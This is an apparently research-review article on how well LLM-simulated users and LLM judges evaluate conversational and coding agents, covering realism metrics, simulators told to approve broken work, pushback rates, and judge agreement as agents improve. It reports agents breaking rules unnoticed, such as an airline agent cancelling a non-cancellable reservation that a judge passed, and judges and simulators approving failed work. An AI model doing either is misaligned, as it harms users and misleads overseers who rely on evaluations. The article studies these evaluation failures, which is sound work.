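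Other recent work uses *SimulatorArena* to study how realistic simulated users' messages are. *MIMESIS* (2026) reruns the style comparisons with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) includes the benchmark's metrics in a perturbation test. But in the original tutoring study, the simulator that the judge found hardest to tell from a person had a correlation of only 0.63 across the 27 groups, compared with 0.77 for the best version.

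### Forty shoppers and their digital twins

*SimulatorArena* does not examine how simulated users rate their own experience. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* with Rufus, the shopping assistant on Amazon's website. Forty people in the United States each used Rufus for two hypothetical purchases. One group looked for a monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding, the other for an office chair and a hiking jacket. They had to add a product to the basket but did not have to pay for it.

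Before shopping, participants answered a long survey about their background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine. The researchers turned each person's answers into a written persona and gave it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which acted as that person's "digital twin". The twin used the real Amazon site through software that simplified each page and let it click and type. It repeated the person's tasks, then answered the same questions the person had answered about the experience. The personas also drew on participants' behaviour and feedback from the shopping sessions, so the twins may have had some information about the reactions they had to predict.

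| Average per session | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product (1–5) | 4.50 | 3.97 |

The twins' conversations were about as long as the people's, but the twins explored more widely. When Sun and colleagues compared the sequences of actions, the average similarity between a person and their twin was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The person and the twin chose the same product in only one session in 80 (1.3%).

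The twins' decisions on whether to buy matched people's much better, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. But this score is weak evidence of how well a twin imitates its person, because every participant found something to buy. A program that always bought something would have matched them perfectly.

People's and twins' answers did not differ significantly on most survey questions, including how helpful, enjoyable and trustworthy Rufus was. With 40 people, moderate differences could easily have gone undetected. The written comments differed more. Some participants complained that Rufus got their gender wrong or showed fewer options than an ordinary search, while the twins mostly praised its efficiency and rarely mentioned frustration.

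The twins were less satisfied with their purchases than people were, by 0.53 points on average. These reported averages contradict the paper's conclusion that the twins overestimated satisfaction. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people or twins more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search, and its text gives no averages that would show which is correct.

The twins' lower satisfaction does not necessarily mean that they rate harshly. Each twin rated the product it had chosen, which was nearly always different from the one its person chose. If a twin bought a worse chair, a lower rating would be correct. The result therefore does not contradict the customer-service studies, where GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same conversations as people did and were more generous.

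The size of the error behind the 0.53-point gap must have varied between sessions, because the standard deviation was 0.91 for people's ratings and 0.59 for twins' ratings. If every twin had rated its purchase exactly 0.53 points below its person's rating, the two standard deviations would be equal.

Whether it also changed the order is unknown. Suppose three shoppers give ratings of 5, 4 and 3. Their twins might give 4.2, 3.7 and 3.2, which preserves the order, or 3.2, 3.7 and 4.2, which reverses it. The twins' average and spread are the same in both cases. The correlation between people's ratings and their twins' would distinguish the two, but Sun and colleagues report only the averages and spreads of the satisfaction ratings, even though they matched every twin to a person. They also tested only one assistant, so the twins never had to say which of two was better.

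## Simulated users that approve broken work

Comparing a simulator's ratings with people's, as Sun and Lu's team did with Rufus, requires human raters. Developers often use a cheaper method and score the simulated conversations on whether the messages read like a person's, whether the simulator stays in character, and whether it asks for what the original user asked for. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, which researchers at UCLA and the company Arena posted in November 2026, tests whether such scores fall when a simulator has a known fault, such as approving broken work.

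### Replaying a session with a faulty user

The researchers started from real sessions in which people had agents make things such as web apps, games and images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and wrote a profile of the user, covering their goal, requirements, writing style and when they would be finished. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent. It opened with the user's real first message and files, and at later turns it could read the text files in the agent's workspace and a summary of any tool errors. The researchers instructed it to accept work only if the evidence supported the agent's claims.

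Each of these control replays had a counterpart with the same session and agent but one deliberate fault in the simulator. To make a simulator approve broken work, the researchers told it to accept whatever the agent delivered and to keep going until at least its sixth message. The simulator stayed polite and on topic.

They scored both replays with measures adapted from three earlier projects. Dou and colleagues' *SimulatorArena* supplied ratings of how closely a simulator resembles the real user, a test of whether a language model can tell it from a person, and ratings of the assistant. *SWE-Together* supplied measures of how many of the user's original requests the simulator makes and how often it corrects the agent. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing customer-facing agents, uses a language model to check whether each message is consistent with the simulator's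 profile, goal and background knowledge.

For each pair of replays, the researchers subtracted the faulty replay's score from the control's. A measure detects a fault if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely above zero. They repeated the comparison on groups of 100 sessions. A suite gets credit for a fault if any of its measures detects it in either comparison, even if the faulty replays score higher on its other measures.

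| Fault given to the simulator | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses the errors of one chosen agent | no | no | no |
| Approves broken work | yes | no | no |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | yes | yes | yes |
| Stops early | no | no | yes |
| States every requirement at the start | yes | yes | yes |
| Pursues an altered goal | no | yes | no |
| Forgets the requirements | no | no | yes |
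| Writes in a different style | yes | no | yes |
| Helps the agent debug | yes | yes | yes |
| Switches language | yes | yes | no |
| Faults detected | 6 | 5 | 6 |

None of the three suites detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. *SimulatorArena*'s one success on broken work came from a single measure, the similarity of the simulator's writing style to the user's, which fell by 0.10 points. The instruction had slightly changed how the simulator wrote, but no measure in the suite detected that the simulator's approvals no longer depended on the work.

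The combined scores are more worrying, because a developer choosing between simulators is likely to look at a single total. The next table gives the chance that control replays outscored replays with a simulator told to approve broken work. This chance would be 50% if the fault had no effect on the total.

| Combined score | Single replays | Groups, half of them faulty | Groups, all faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
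| SimulatorArena | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| VISTA | 37% | 7% | 0% |
| SWE-Together | 29% | 2% | 0% |

A developer who compared whole groups of sessions by any of these totals would almost always choose the simulator that approves everything.

### Why approval can raise a realism score

*VISTA* shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose an agent claims to have made a logo and the simulator replies "perfect, now do the banner". The reply passes the consistency check because it fits a profile of someone who wants a logo and a banner. The judge compares the message with the profile, so it never has to open the logo file. A complaint is more likely to fail the check because it has to name a particular defect or requirement, and each detail could contradict the profile. That may be why the approving simulator scored higher on all three of Lu and colleagues' consistency measures.

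Comparing simulators with real users doesn't remove the problem. By *SimulatorArena*'s measures, the approving simulator interacted more like the real user than the control did, by 0.27 points. The language model that tried to pick out simulators also identified the approving simulator about 9 percentage points less often than the control.

This is probably because the control simulator objected more than people do. Its sessions ran longer than real ones, and the simulators corrected the agent more often than real users did. If people often don't object, a simulator that never objects can be closer to the average user than one that carefully checks its files.

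Part of the result for the combined scores comes from how the researchers adapted the earlier measures. *SWE-Together* counts corrections to describe the agent, on the reasoning that a good agent needs fewer, and reports the count separately from the agent's score. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* instead uses the count to measure the simulator's quality, and treats fewer corrections as better. The approving simulator scored about 7 lower on the count, while the measures of whether it made the original requests barely changed. The rise in the combined score must therefore come almost entirely from the missing complaints. *SimulatorArena*'s rating of the assistant, which rose by about one point, has the same problem. The result for *VISTA* is stronger evidence because Lu and colleagues propose their consistency measures as tests of a simulator's realism.

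### A suite designed to detect all ten faults

The researchers then built a suite of their own, which scores simulators at three levels.

The first level is the ranking of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the user's messages, and each session receives

satisfaction = acceptances + stop − corrections − rejections

where the stop is worth one point. The researchers average this over an agent's labelled messages, rank the agents, and compare the ranking with one based on real users' reactions. Their measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The same model labels the real users' reactions, so the reference is again satisfaction. Agreement with it does not show that the higher-ranked agents did better work.

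The second level compares groups of simulated and real users, for example in how often they report bugs or ask the agent to proceed. The third checks whether each simulated user kept the original user's goal, requirements and character, including the user's standards for judging the work.

This suite detected all ten faults, but the researchers designed it after seeing what the other suites missed and tested it on the same faults. Some detections were also narrow. Favouritism lowered tau by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. *SimulatorArena*'s own ranking fell by 0.03, with an interval that just touched zero, so it counted as a miss. If the test used the same nine agents as the researchers' later comparison, a single swapped pair would change tau by 0.056. The fall was consistent, though. When the favoured agent's replays all came from the biased simulator, the new measure separated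 biased from unbiased groups almost perfectly.

Approving broken work lowered three of the suite's scores. The mix of user actions moved away from that of real users in all 200 draws. On scales from 0 to 1, the score for keeping the user's character fell by 0.05 and the score for keeping the user's goal fell by about 0.06. On single replays, the suite's best measure ranked the control higher only 63% of the time, counting ties as half, so it helps little in deciding whether to trust one conversation.

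A more serious weakness appears when only some of the simulated users approve everything. The score for the mix of actions is

S = 100 × Σ min(*p*(simulated), *p*(real))

where *p* is the share of messages of each type and the sum runs over all types. Suppose there are only two types, approvals and objections, and real users approve in 50% of their messages. The control simulator is too critical and approves in 30%, while the faulty one approves in 90%.

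| Share of replays with the faulty simulator | Approvals in the whole group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80 |
| A quarter | 45% | 95 |
| Half | 60% | 90 |
| All | 90% | 60 |

These numbers are invented, but the study's results show the same pattern. The clean group outscored the mixed group only 14% of the time when a quarter of the replays were faulty, and 17% of the time when half were. It scored higher every time only when all the replays were faulty. A few simulated users who approve anything can offset others who complain too much, which makes the average look more human.

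The suite also measures how users react to errors. It takes the probability of a negative reply after an agent turn with an execution error, subtracts the probability after a turn without one, and compares the result for simulated and real users. This measure did not detect false approval. The approving simulators came closer to real users than the controls did in 88% of draws, although the range of differences included zero. One possible explanation is that agents often fix such errors themselves before the user notices, while the control simulator reads a summary of them. The measure also doesn't test whether a simulator can tell if the finished work is sound.

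People found the faults hard to spot too. Two raters tried to identify the faulty replay in each pair. They were right 66% of the time when the fault was approving broken work and 56% of the time overall, counting "unsure" as half right. When the simulator switched language, they were right 68% of the time and agreed with each other on only 10% of pairs. A language switch should be obvious, so the raters may have been unclear about the task. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well attentive people could do.

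### Six simulators on 351 sessions

The researchers next applied their suite to six simulators with no added faults, using 351 sessions from 348 users in 23 languages. Three simulators use the researchers' own profile-based design with different models.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Groups of users | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
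| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three levels. The *SimulatorArena* simulator's ranking of the nine agents was closest to real users' ranking, with a tau of 0.67 against 0.44 for the profile-based simulator with Sonnet 5. This means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, only four more than the other simulator's 26. The researchers report no confidence intervals for these scores, and the one-point difference in the overall score means little.

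The profile-based simulators also have an advantage at the individual level, because their profiles come from the same sessions that the suite uses to check goals, requirements and character. But the profiles can contain errors. In one session, the original agent chose two speech models for a voice assistant, and the profile listed both as the user's requirements. A new agent that chose better models could then displease the simulated user for reasons the real user would not recognise.

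The more important limitation for a developer who wants a trustworthy verdict is that none of the three columns measures how often a simulator approves failed work. A simulator could approve half of the failed work and still score high on each level if it approved every agent's failures at about the same rate, resembled the average user and kept to its profile in most other respects.

### False approvals without an instruction

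The experiments with deliberate faults show how scores change when a simulator approves everything, but not how often an ordinary simulator approves bad work. They also don't show how often the faulty simulator did so, because a simulator told to accept broken work may have been given acceptable work. According to the language model that checked the final files, the approving replays met a larger share of the user's requirements than the controls, by about 10 percentage points. The user's praise may have influenced the model, which also read the conversations. Another possibility is that the control user's extra demands led the agent to damage acceptable work.

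*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* includes false approvals by simulators that had no such instruction. In one session, a user wanted a YouTube channel with a name, description, logo and banner. One agent made the logo and banner files. Another wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator and left the workspace empty. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Its approval of the second is a little ambiguous because it also asked for details it could use directly, but it never mentioned the missing images.

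In another session, a user wanted a payment card as an 8K image, and the simulator's profile included this requirement. The agent delivered an image of 1920 × 1080 pixels. The simulator identified the discrepancy but approved the file on the grounds that the lower resolution was good enough for WhatsApp. The real user had repeatedly asked for high resolution and never accepted a lower one. Better access to the files would not have helped, because the simulator had already identified the problem and waived the requirement.

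These cases show that false approvals occur without prompting, but the researchers don't report how often. They had 20,100 replays. A person could have measured the share of wrong approvals directly by opening the files from a random sample of approved replays and counting how many failed the user's requirements.

In *Wrong Together*, a study of survey answers, Zerhoudi (2026) found that six language models shared 58% of their error variance. This suggests that running several simulators and looking for disagreement would not catch every mistake.

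In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested unaltered simulators with a method that comes closer to measuring a rate. They took 89 recorded sessions with coding agents in which the user had objected to something, such as a change committed too early. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the offending actions and another told to avoid them. A simulator that reacts as the user did should object to the first agent but not to the second.

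To score a replay, they multiplied the share of goals met by a factor for the user's effort:

score = *s* × (*n*(real) + 1) / (*n*(simulated) + 1)

Here *s* is the share of goals met, and *n* is the number of messages the user sent after the opening request. An agent that provokes complaints therefore loses points even if it finishes the work.

| Simulator | Similarity of replies to the real user's (0–100) | Wins for the agent that avoided the actions |
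|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 25.6 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 66.3% |

Only *SWE-WhatIf*'s result was significantly above the 50% expected from a simulator that did not distinguish between the two agents. *SWE-Together*'s simulator wrote replies far more like the real user's than the goal-prompted simulator did, but it was no better at distinguishing an agent that repeated a known annoyance from one that avoided it. This is independent evidence that a simulator can write realistic messages and still react weakly to what the agent does.

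According to a language model's labels, 96.1% of the replays with *SWE-Together*'s simulator contained at least one passive turn, in which the simulator accepted the agent's action or told it to continue. The simulator follows a script of the user's recorded objections, and it often had no fitting line when the new agent departed from the recorded path. By default it then stays silent, and the replay resumes with a neutral request to continue. Passive turns are therefore not always approvals, so 96.1% is not a false-approval rate. They affect the agent's score in a similar way, however, because the agent receives no complaint when it should. Kim and colleagues devised both the test and the simulator that performed best on it, so replication by another group would strengthen the comparison.

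### Objections when the assistant is right and when it is wrong

Researchers can also use real conversations to compare what people and simulators do in the same situation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the user stated an opinion or claim and the assistant then clearly challenged or endorsed it.

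This left 1,777 conversations, 855 with a challenge and 922 with an endorsement. A simulator (GPT-6 Luna in most of the tests) read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Huang then compared it with the message the real user had sent.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled the messages without being told who or what had written them. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant wrote, or insisted on the original position. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each, so it was no more likely to object when the assistant contradicted it than when the assistant agreed.

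To find out what did drive its objections, Huang had GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether the assistant's position was correct. GPT-6.1 Sol decided whether the user's claim was right when the assistant endorsed it, and whether the disagreement was justified when the assistant challenged it. For challenges, "incorrect" often meant that the assistant's objection or refusal was unwarranted.

| Assistant's reply | Judged | Pushback by real users | Pushback by GPT-6 Luna |
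|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge | incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement | correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement | incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

People and the simulator objected about equally often when the assistant was right to challenge the user, but when it was wrong, the simulator objected two to five times as often as people did. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator, which was supposed to play a user with that view, explained why the view was mistaken.

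On errors of this kind, GPT-6 Luna was less lenient than people, unlike the approving simulator and the cooperative customers on τ-bench. The kind of error may matter, because a model can recognise a false claim about physics from the text alone, whereas the simulated customer cannot see a wrong entry in an order database. But pushback is a single reply in the middle of a conversation, not a verdict. Someone who lets a false claim pass may still be dissatisfied, and the table leaves out people who simply left.

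The correctness labels are the weakest part of the study. Huang added this analysis after seeing the main results, and no person checked the labels. The judge belongs to the same model family as the simulator, so the two may make the same factual errors. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the challenges, its kappa with the first judge was only 0.52. Under the new labels, GPT-6 Luna's pushback still rose from 25% to 50% when the assistant was wrong, but real users' pushback also rose, from 14% to 27%. People may therefore respond to correctness more than the table suggests.

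Other simulators behaved differently. In about 200 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50% of challenges and Claude Haiku 4.5 after 13.5%, compared with about 21% for real users. A developer who switched from Sonnet to Haiku would get a much less critical simulated user from the same instructions.

Huang tried two ways of making GPT-6 Luna behave more like people. Giving it real users' replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still objected equally often to challenges and endorsements. Instructing it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better on endorsements of false claims, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. Pushback after incorrect challenges barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. The new instructions also raised the share of cases in which the simulator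 declined to reply from 3.5% to 13.1%.

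## How agreement changes with the strength of the agent

Developers often check a simulator against people using one agent, then use the simulator to judge better agents. Its agreement with people can change as the agents improve. A better agent fails less often, which changes most measures of agreement even if the simulator judges successes and failures as accurately as before. The remaining failures may also be harder to detect.

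### One simulator and four agents

Here, the simulator from the example of 200 returns judges four agents of different strength. As before, it approves 90% of successful tasks and 30% of failed ones.

| Agent's success rate | Tasks approved | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Wrong-approval share | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 74% | 0.42 | 57% | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.60 | 25% | 13% |
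| 80% | 78% | 86% | 0.58 | 8% | 36% |
| 95% | 87% | 89% | 0.34 | 2% | 73% |

In 200 conversations with the weakest agent, the simulator approves 48 failures and rejects 4 successes. With the strongest, it approves 3 failures and rejects 19 successes. False rejections outnumber false approvals once the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time, although the simulator has not changed. Two studies of the same simulator could therefore correctly report opposite biases if they used agents of different strengths.

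From the second-strongest agent to the strongest, raw agreement rises while kappa falls. Raw agreement rises because the simulator recognises successes better than failures, and the strongest agent succeeds more often. Kappa falls because more agreement is expected by chance. With the strongest agent, a program that approved everything would be right 95% of the time, more often than the simulator. Kappa measured with one agent is therefore a poor predictor of kappa with a much stronger one.

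The simulator also makes the agents look more alike than they are. The share of tasks it approves is 0.3 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the agent's true success rate. This overstates the weakest agent's success rate by 22 points and understates the strongest's by 8. *GAUGE* found a similar pattern, with satisfaction exceeding success mainly for weak agents. The 15-point gap between the two best agents shrinks to 9 points, so telling them apart takes nearly four times as many conversations with the simulator's verdicts as with the true outcomes.

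A developer who reads the rejected conversations to find bugs will notice the change most. With the weakest agent, almost every rejected conversation is a real failure, while with the strongest, nearly three in four are false alarms.

### Agreement with people for agents from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5

All of this assumes that the simulator's two approval rates stay the same. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) report a model's agreement with people separately for four agents. They used τ²-bench's airline tasks and ToolSandbox, which tests an assistant on chores such as sending messages and setting reminders.

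GPT-4.1 both played the user and served as the judge. The judge read the conversation, the agent's tool calls, and a list of subgoals such as "Agent should enable Wifi", then decided whether the agent had achieved each subgoal. The final verdict was the majority vote over several runs. People then labeled a sample of the same subgoals.

| Agent | Airline: subgoals achieved | Airline: kappa | ToolSandbox: subgoals achieved | ToolSandbox: kappa |
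|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 0.93 | 88% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 0.71 | 89% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 0.84 | 78% | 0.92 |

The shares of subgoals achieved are the judge's figures for the full test sets, averaged over simulated expert and novice users. GPT-5 is the newest of the four models but achieved the fewest subgoals on ToolSandbox, so a newer model is not always the stronger agent.

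In both tests, the judge agreed with people more closely on the two weaker agents than on the two stronger ones. This pattern is expected from the way kappa is calculated when failures become rare, but the samples are too small to confirm it. Each kappa comes from 27 to 42 subgoals in nine or ten conversations. The 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini must reflect a single disagreement, and the 0.60 for GPT-4.1 could result from only a handful. GPT-4.1 was also the judge in that case, so self-preference is another possible reason for the low figure.

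The study's method makes agreement look higher than it would be for a simulated user's verdict on a whole task. When people labeled a subgoal "ambiguous", Chong and colleagues counted it as agreement. They also measured agreement on individual subgoals, and a typical airline task has about four. If the judge matched people on 95% of subgoals and its errors were independent, it would match them on all four in only 81% of tasks.

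Most importantly, the judge had the tool calls and a description of the correct outcome, whereas τ-bench's simulated customer has to rely on the agent's messages. Even with this information, the judge can miss what Chong and colleagues call silent failures, in which the database did not change but nothing in the record shows it.

A judge with the answers can also agree closely with people on whole tasks. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone for a user whose requests leave out details. The judge had the user's profile, the missing details, screenshots and a checklist. It matched human annotators on task success in 97% of 100 runs (kappa 0.94).

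The result pools runs from seven agents, so it does not show whether agreement depends on an agent's strength. The agents succeeded on between 26% and 48% of tasks, a range in which a high kappa is comparatively easy to reach. If the judge misjudged 3% of successes and 3% of failures, its kappa would be 0.94 for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.75 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

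### A judge that repeats itself

Agreement is far lower when the judge does not know the answer. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a judge read 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of conversations. Testing only the judge's consistency would not have revealed this disagreement.

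In one conversation, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's rules did not allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on whether it also had the airline's rules or a longer transcript.

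A stronger judge model still passed six of the 11. When given the rules, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. That would be a poor tradeoff with a good agent. By the arithmetic above, if an agent succeeds 95% of the time and a judge catches every failure but rejects 60% of successes, 92% of the judge's rejections would be wrong.

Im also tried a much simpler check, which compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 cases without a language model. But it only works if someone specifies in advance whether a change is expected, which a company usually doesn't know for a real customer's request.

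### Failures by stronger agents are easier to approve

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a judge's behavior stays the same as agents improve. Li used published results from 35 versions of a simple coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, most of which differ in the underlying model. Each version tried to fix the same 250 software bugs, and each project's own tests determined whether the fix worked. Three language models then judged the fixes without seeing the test results.

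The judges approved failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. Li found the same pattern when comparing failures on the same task, so differences in which tasks the agents failed don't fully explain it. In a follow-up on the same bugs with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, the rank correlation between an agent's strength and the judges' false approvals averaged 0.94. The judges also got worse at separating good fixes from bad ones as the agents got stronger.

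A plausible explanation is that better agents make subtler mistakes. Suppose a simulator approves 10% of obvious failures and 60% of hidden ones. If 60% of an agent's failures are obvious, its false-approval rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%. If an upgrade removes most of the obvious failures, so that only 20% of the remaining failures are obvious, the rate rises to 50%, even though the simulator's approval rate for each kind of failure is unchanged.

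The wrong-approval share can hide this change. If the simulator in the first table approved 50% of the strongest agent's failures instead of 30%, its wrong-approval share would rise only from 2% to 3%. A developer who saw the share fall from 25% to 3% as the agent improved could easily conclude that the simulator had become better at spotting failures.

Errors in the tests could also produce some of Li's result. Suppose the tests wrongly fail 3 good fixes in every 100 tasks. Those three would be a small share of the failures for a weak agent that fails 80 tasks, but most of the failures for a strong agent that fails only five. A judge that approves 90% of good fixes and 30% of bad ones would then appear to wrongly approve at most 32% of the weak agent's failures and 66% of the strong agent's. Li treats the tests as a reference standard rather than as the truth, and no independent person has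 yet reviewed the fixes. The follow-up reuses the same bugs and tests, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

These judges read code rather than playing users, so the effect may differ in size for a simulated customer. But Li also tested four judges on two τ-bench agents, and their errors depended on which agent they were judging, even when the task and outcome were the same. One judge favored the agent whose success rate was nine points lower, because it penalized the other agent for a procedural habit that the state check ignores. So a judge can treat two agents differently for reasons that have little to do with their strength.

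### A good and a bad shopping assistant

Google Research's *ConvApparel* contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 people looked for clothes or shoes. Without telling them, the researchers sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one. The bad assistant subtly misread requests, dwelt on minor details, offered irrelevant "fun facts" and returned worse search results.

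After each conversation, participants went back through it turn by turn and ticked the feelings they had had.

| Participants' reports | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Frustrated | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Confused | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Conversation felt natural | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Most people did not report frustration with the bad assistant, and the drop in how often people accepted a recommendation was not statistically significant.

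A language model that read the transcripts also rated the good assistant as more satisfying, but it exaggerated the difference, giving the good assistant higher satisfaction and lower frustration than participants had reported. By contrast, the fixed simulator in the first table makes agents look more alike. If the model's ratings and the participants' are on comparable scales, the model's errors must have differed between the two assistants, because a judge with fixed error rates could not have widened the gap.

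In *ConvApparel*, Kendall's tau between the model's predictions of satisfaction in individual conversations and the participants' own answers was only 0.165. Human annotators did no better, at 0.155, but the model and the annotators agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.579. As in *GAUGE*, the model was a fair substitute for people reading a transcript, but neither the model nor the annotators predicted well how the person in the conversation had felt.

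Google Research then tested three simulators built on its Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, which allowed it to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples before each message, and the third had been fine-tuned on human conversations. To see how the second and third would react to an unfamiliar kind of agent, the researchers gave them data only from people who had talked with the good assistant, then had both simulators talk with the bad one.

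The simulator given only instructions remained "unnaturally polite and patient", while the other two became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. A simulated user that stays patient with a bad assistant will probably rate it too generously. This concern also applies to the customer-service studies, where most of the simulators relied on written instructions.

The researchers measured how far each simulator's behaviour was from people's with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. These are the distances for conversations with the bad assistant:

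| Behaviour | Instructions only | Examples from good assistant | Fine-tuned on good assistant | Fine-tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Stating preferences | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Rejecting recommendations | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The simulators that had learned from human conversations were closer to people on nearly every behaviour. One model was fine-tuned only on conversations with the good assistant, and another was also fine-tuned on conversations with the bad one. The model trained only on the good assistant was closer to people who had used the bad assistant, so learning how people react to a bad assistant cannot explain its success. Some behaviours may differ so little between people who used the good assistant and people who used the bad one that a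 simulator can match both groups without adapting much. For example, the difference in people's acceptance of recommendations was not statistically significant.

The experiment also does not test a simulator's own verdict. The researchers had the judge model infer the simulators' satisfaction from the transcripts instead of asking them, so the judge's tendency to exaggerate affects those results too. The distances cover only the simulators' behavior in conversation, not their satisfaction.

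### Why strong agents are expensive to audit

If a simulator's habits can change with the agent, a developer needs to measure them again for each new version. This becomes more expensive as the agent improves. Suppose the true false-approval rate is 10% and the developer wants to estimate it to within 4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of failed tasks required is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.04² ≈ 216

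Only failures count towards this number, and a strong agent produces few of them.

| Agent's success rate | Conversations needed for 216 failures | Conversations needed for 216 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 270 | 1,080 |
| 50% | 432 | 432 |
| 80% | 1,080 | 270 |
| 95% | 4,320 | 227 |

With the strongest agent, measuring a false-rejection rate of the same size would take only 227 conversations, while measuring the false-approval rate would take 4,320, or 19 times as many. When a state check can find the failures automatically, the extra conversations mostly take computing time. But in tutoring or writing, where people have to decide whether the agent succeeded, they would need to rate all 4,320 conversations to find the 216 failures.

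It takes less work to collect failures from an older agent, or from one that the developer has broken on purpose. But these may be obvious failures that the new agent no longer makes. Regularly checking the simulator against a fixed set of old conversations has a similar weakness. Li points out that this check can reveal a change in the judge, but not an error that the new agent's conversations cause.

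A developer could also correct the simulator's scores with the error rates measured on the old version. If the simulator approves a share *q* of tasks, the corrected success rate is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *f* is its old false-approval rate and *s* is the share of successes it used to approve. The correction is exact as long as neither rate has changed. Suppose, though, that the agent's true success rate rises from 75% to 80% while the simulator's false-approval rate rises from 30% to 50%, and it still approves 90% of successes. The simulator's raw approvals rise from 75% to 82%, which overstates the 5-point improvement by 2 points. Corrected with the old rates, the new version's success rate comes out at 87%, an apparent improvement of 12 points.

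The correction makes things worse because it divides any error from the changed rates by *s* − *f*, which is 0.6 here and smaller for a simulator that is worse at telling success from failure. On the coding agents, Li found that correcting with the old version's rates raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from noise in the old rates, which the division also magnifies.

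Li instead recommends having people or tests check a sample of the same tasks for both versions and using the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks to refine the estimate. But the verdicts help less in a comparison than in estimating a single success rate. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few tasks where a verdict can reveal a difference. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain from adding the verdicts shrinks by the factor

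(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*ₑ)

where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes and *r*ₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. For example, verdicts that make 100 checked tasks worth 156 when estimating one success rate would make them worth only 121 in a comparison with *r* = 0.7 and *r*ₑ = 0.2. The saving in Li's data was smaller still. With 80 checked tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by 5%, about as much as checking nine more tasks would have done.

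## Training runs in which approval rose and outcomes did not

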